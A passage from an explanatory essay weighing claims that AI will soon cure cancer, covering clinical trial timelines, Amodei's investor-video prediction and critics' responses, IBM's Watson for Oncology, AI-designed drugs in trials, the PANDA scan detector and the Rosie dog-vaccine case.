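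The other part concerns trials. Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows them down, but blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a large, careful study. The leukaemia drug imatinib shows how quickly an excellent drug can be approved. Doctors gave it to the first patient in June 1998, nearly everyone on an adequate dose improved, and American regulators approved it in May 2001, after less than three years rather than the average 10.5.

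Imatinib is good evidence that average durations don't set a lower limit. However, it treats an unusually simple cancer, in which a single abnormal protein drives the disease in almost every patient. Researchers spent decades establishing this before anyone designed the drug. Few common tumours depend so heavily on one protein.

New measurements can shorten trials too. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, tests can now find one cancer cell among 100,000 or more normal ones. In 2024 an expert panel advised American regulators to accept such a test as early evidence that a drug works, so companies could apply for approval without waiting for relapses. But researchers could justify the test only by pooling data from earlier trials that had followed patients for years. A superintelligence might invent a better test, but it would still have to wait once to find out whether the test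 predicts survival. After that, every trial could be faster.

Amodei gives good reasons to think that trials could be much shorter. It is less clear that shorter trials require superintelligence, because human scientists developed imatinib and the myeloma test.

### "Relics of the past"

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. According to Constantin, Amodei said in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade".

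This goes further than the 2024 essay. The essay's five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives, but an investor would naturally assume the video's decade starts now. The essay also conceded that cancer is the hardest of these diseases to eliminate, as Guzmán notes in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*. In July, Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In August, he wrote on X that most people find it "deceptive" to say that AI will cure cancer, as Kalinic points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*.

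At the average pace, a drug that wins approval in November 2036 would have entered its first human trial in about May 2026. To meet the deadline, AI would have to make trials much faster, or the necessary drugs would have to be in trials already. Trials as fast as imatinib's would leave about seven years to find the drugs, but AI would need to find them for dozens of cancers.

Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, called the timetable impossible and said it was unclear whether people like Amodei know very little about medicine or are deliberately misleading the public. But ExtremNews' *Lauterbach* reports that, while still minister, he predicted that AI would help doctors essentially cure cancer and dementia, or at least make them rare, in 20 to 30 years. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long this will take, by a factor of two or three.

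Drug company executives were also sceptical. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly wrote that curing these diseases within ten years would be amazing but wasn't likely, because "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and randomised trials in people take a long time. Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca thought the claim about cancer was "maybe a little bit of a jump". Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, called a technology executive's prediction of cures for 90% of human disease in seven years "complete BS". He said that Vertex had used about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug.

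Leiden's test is hard to interpret without knowing what human chemists would have found in the same data, since the 10,000 compounds may not include a good drug. All of these people also have a financial interest in their claims, since Amodei was raising money from investors and the executives run companies whose value depends on drug development remaining difficult.

Narasimhan's forecast is more useful because it is specific and because he both runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. He told the Financial Times that AI can already cut up to two years from the four that drug discovery takes. Within a decade, he expects the whole process to shrink from 12 years to eight, and he hopes the success rate of drugs entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. If both happen, companies will get 50% more drugs from the same number of candidates, four years sooner. That would be a large improvement,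 but it would not eliminate cancer by 2036.

He thinks progress might speed up if regulators became convinced that a model could reliably predict how a drug behaves in the body, because they might then accept smaller trials. But he thinks people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, and he expects tests in animals and people to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. His view supports the position that neither narrow nor general AI will bring a quick cure.

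### Watson for Oncology

IBM made similar promises in the 2010s, after its program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It developed Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program ranked the possible treatments.

In 2018 STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was bleeding severely. The New York doctors had trained it largely on invented patients, a few hundred or fewer for each type of cancer, and on their own preferences. IBM often judged the program by how frequently it agreed with doctors, which doesn't show whether patients who followed its advice lived longer. IBM later stopped selling the product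 and in 2022 agreed to sell most of its health data business.

Javorsky counts Watson among the failures that technology companies haven't learned from. Its failure supports her point about data, because a more capable program trained on the same invented patients would still have learned one hospital's habits. It is weak evidence about the abilities of current models, which are far more capable and were trained on far more medical text.

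### AI-designed drugs in trials

In November 2026, Rawat reported that American regulators had not yet approved any drug designed by AI. Several have reached the later stages of testing, but "designed by AI" means something different in each case.

- **Rentosertib** treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo.
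- **Zasocitinib** treats psoriasis, a skin disease. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it with physics simulations and some machine learning, and Takeda then bought it. People chose the target, TYK2, which an approved drug already blocked. In two phase 3 trials, more than half of the patients taking it had their psoriasis clear by at least 90%.
- **GB-0895** is an antibody that Generate Biomedicines, which describes itself as an AI-driven company, is testing in phase 3, according to OncoDaily's *Generate Biomedicines’ $400M IPO Puts AI Drug Discovery Back in Focus*. It blocks TSLP, a molecule involved in asthma, and doctors already had an approved antibody against that too.

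AI contributed most to rentosertib, which has had only a short trial with about 18 people in each group. Zasocitinib and GB-0895 have progressed further, but researchers already knew from other drugs that both targets were good. These two drugs are evidence that computers can design good molecules, but much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

None of the three treats cancer. One of the most advanced cancer drugs of this kind is zovegalisib, which entered phase 3 trials for breast cancer in 2025. Relay Therapeutics designed it after simulating how a well-known cancer protein moves. The simulations revealed a place where a drug could attach that earlier drugs had not used.

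In a 2024 review covering all diseases, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate of about half. In phase 2, four out of ten had passed, compared with a usual rate of a little under 30%, but ten drugs are too few to show an improvement. These results would be expected if AI is good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not yet much better than people at choosing what those molecules should do. For now, this supports the view that narrow tools speed up parts of the work, while trials still determine how fast drugs are developed.

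### Finding cancer earlier

Early detection could save lives without any new drug. Pancreatic cancer is a good candidate because it rarely causes symptoms until it has spread, and only about 13% of American patients survive for five years. In 2023 researchers at Alibaba and several hospitals described PANDA, a program that detects pancreatic tumours on ordinary CT scans taken for other reasons. After training on scans from 3,208 patients, it was tested on scans from 20,530 others. It found 93% of the abnormal growths and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of people without one.

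Even such a low false-positive rate matters when a disease is rare. About 13 in 100,000 people develop pancreatic cancer each year. If PANDA scanned 100,000 people and found cancers as reliably as it found growths in general, it would catch about 12 of the 13 and wrongly flag about 100 others. Doctors could still examine that many people further, and the result would be much better than most screening tests achieve.

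Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, doubts that early detection by AI will cure cancer. In *Artificial intelligence and mRNA vaccines are not going to cure cancer*, he argues that some growths that look like cancer would never kill the patient, while other cancers have already spread by the time anyone can see them, so removing either kind doesn't help. He adds that AI can't learn to tell which ones are worth removing, because nobody has a set of cases correctly labelled that way. He also objects that a positive blood test doesn't show surgeons where to cut, but this applies less to PANDA, which works from images.

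Survival statistics can also mislead. If a patient would have died in 2030 anyway, diagnosing the cancer in 2026 instead of 2029 makes survival look three years longer without extending the patient's life. To find out whether PANDA saves lives, researchers would have to compare deaths over several years among people examined with and without its help. Still, a narrow program trained on well-labelled data has done something that radiologists find very difficult, and this is among the best evidence that narrow tools can help substantially with cancer.

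### Rosie

In early 2026, newspapers around the world reported on Rosie, a dog in Sydney with an aggressive skin cancer. Her owner, Paul Conyngham, works in technology and has no training in biology. He asked ChatGPT how to treat her, and it suggested immunotherapy and sequencing the tumour's DNA. Scientists at the University of New South Wales did the sequencing. Conyngham used AI tools, including AlphaFold, to look for mutated proteins that Rosie's immune system might recognise, and the university's RNA specialists used the results to make a vaccine. One large tumour shrank considerably after Rosie received the vaccine, but others did not respond as well.

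Rosie also received an approved immunotherapy, a drug that can shrink such tumours by itself. With one dog and no comparison, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the vaccine, let alone from AI. The case is better evidence that a general model can guide a determined amateur through an unfamiliar field. He still needed a sequencing centre, a laboratory to make the vaccine and vets to give it. He said that getting ethical approval, which took him three months of evenings, was harder than creating the vaccine. This is the kind of obstacle that Javorsky describes.

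A human trial included the comparison group that Rosie's case lacks. Moderna and Merck gave 157 people with high-risk melanoma an approved immunotherapy after surgery, and about two-thirds of them also received a personal vaccine targeting up to 34 mutations that an algorithm had chosen from the patient's own tumour. The vaccine appeared to reduce relapses and deaths by nearly half. Prasad calls the trial too small and unreliable to trust, and notes that regulators have approved only one of the hundreds of therapeutic cancer vaccines studied. In 2024 the companies finished recruiting more than 1,000 patients for a larger trial, but they have to wait to see how many relapse, and a better algorithm for choosing mutations wouldn't shorten that wait.
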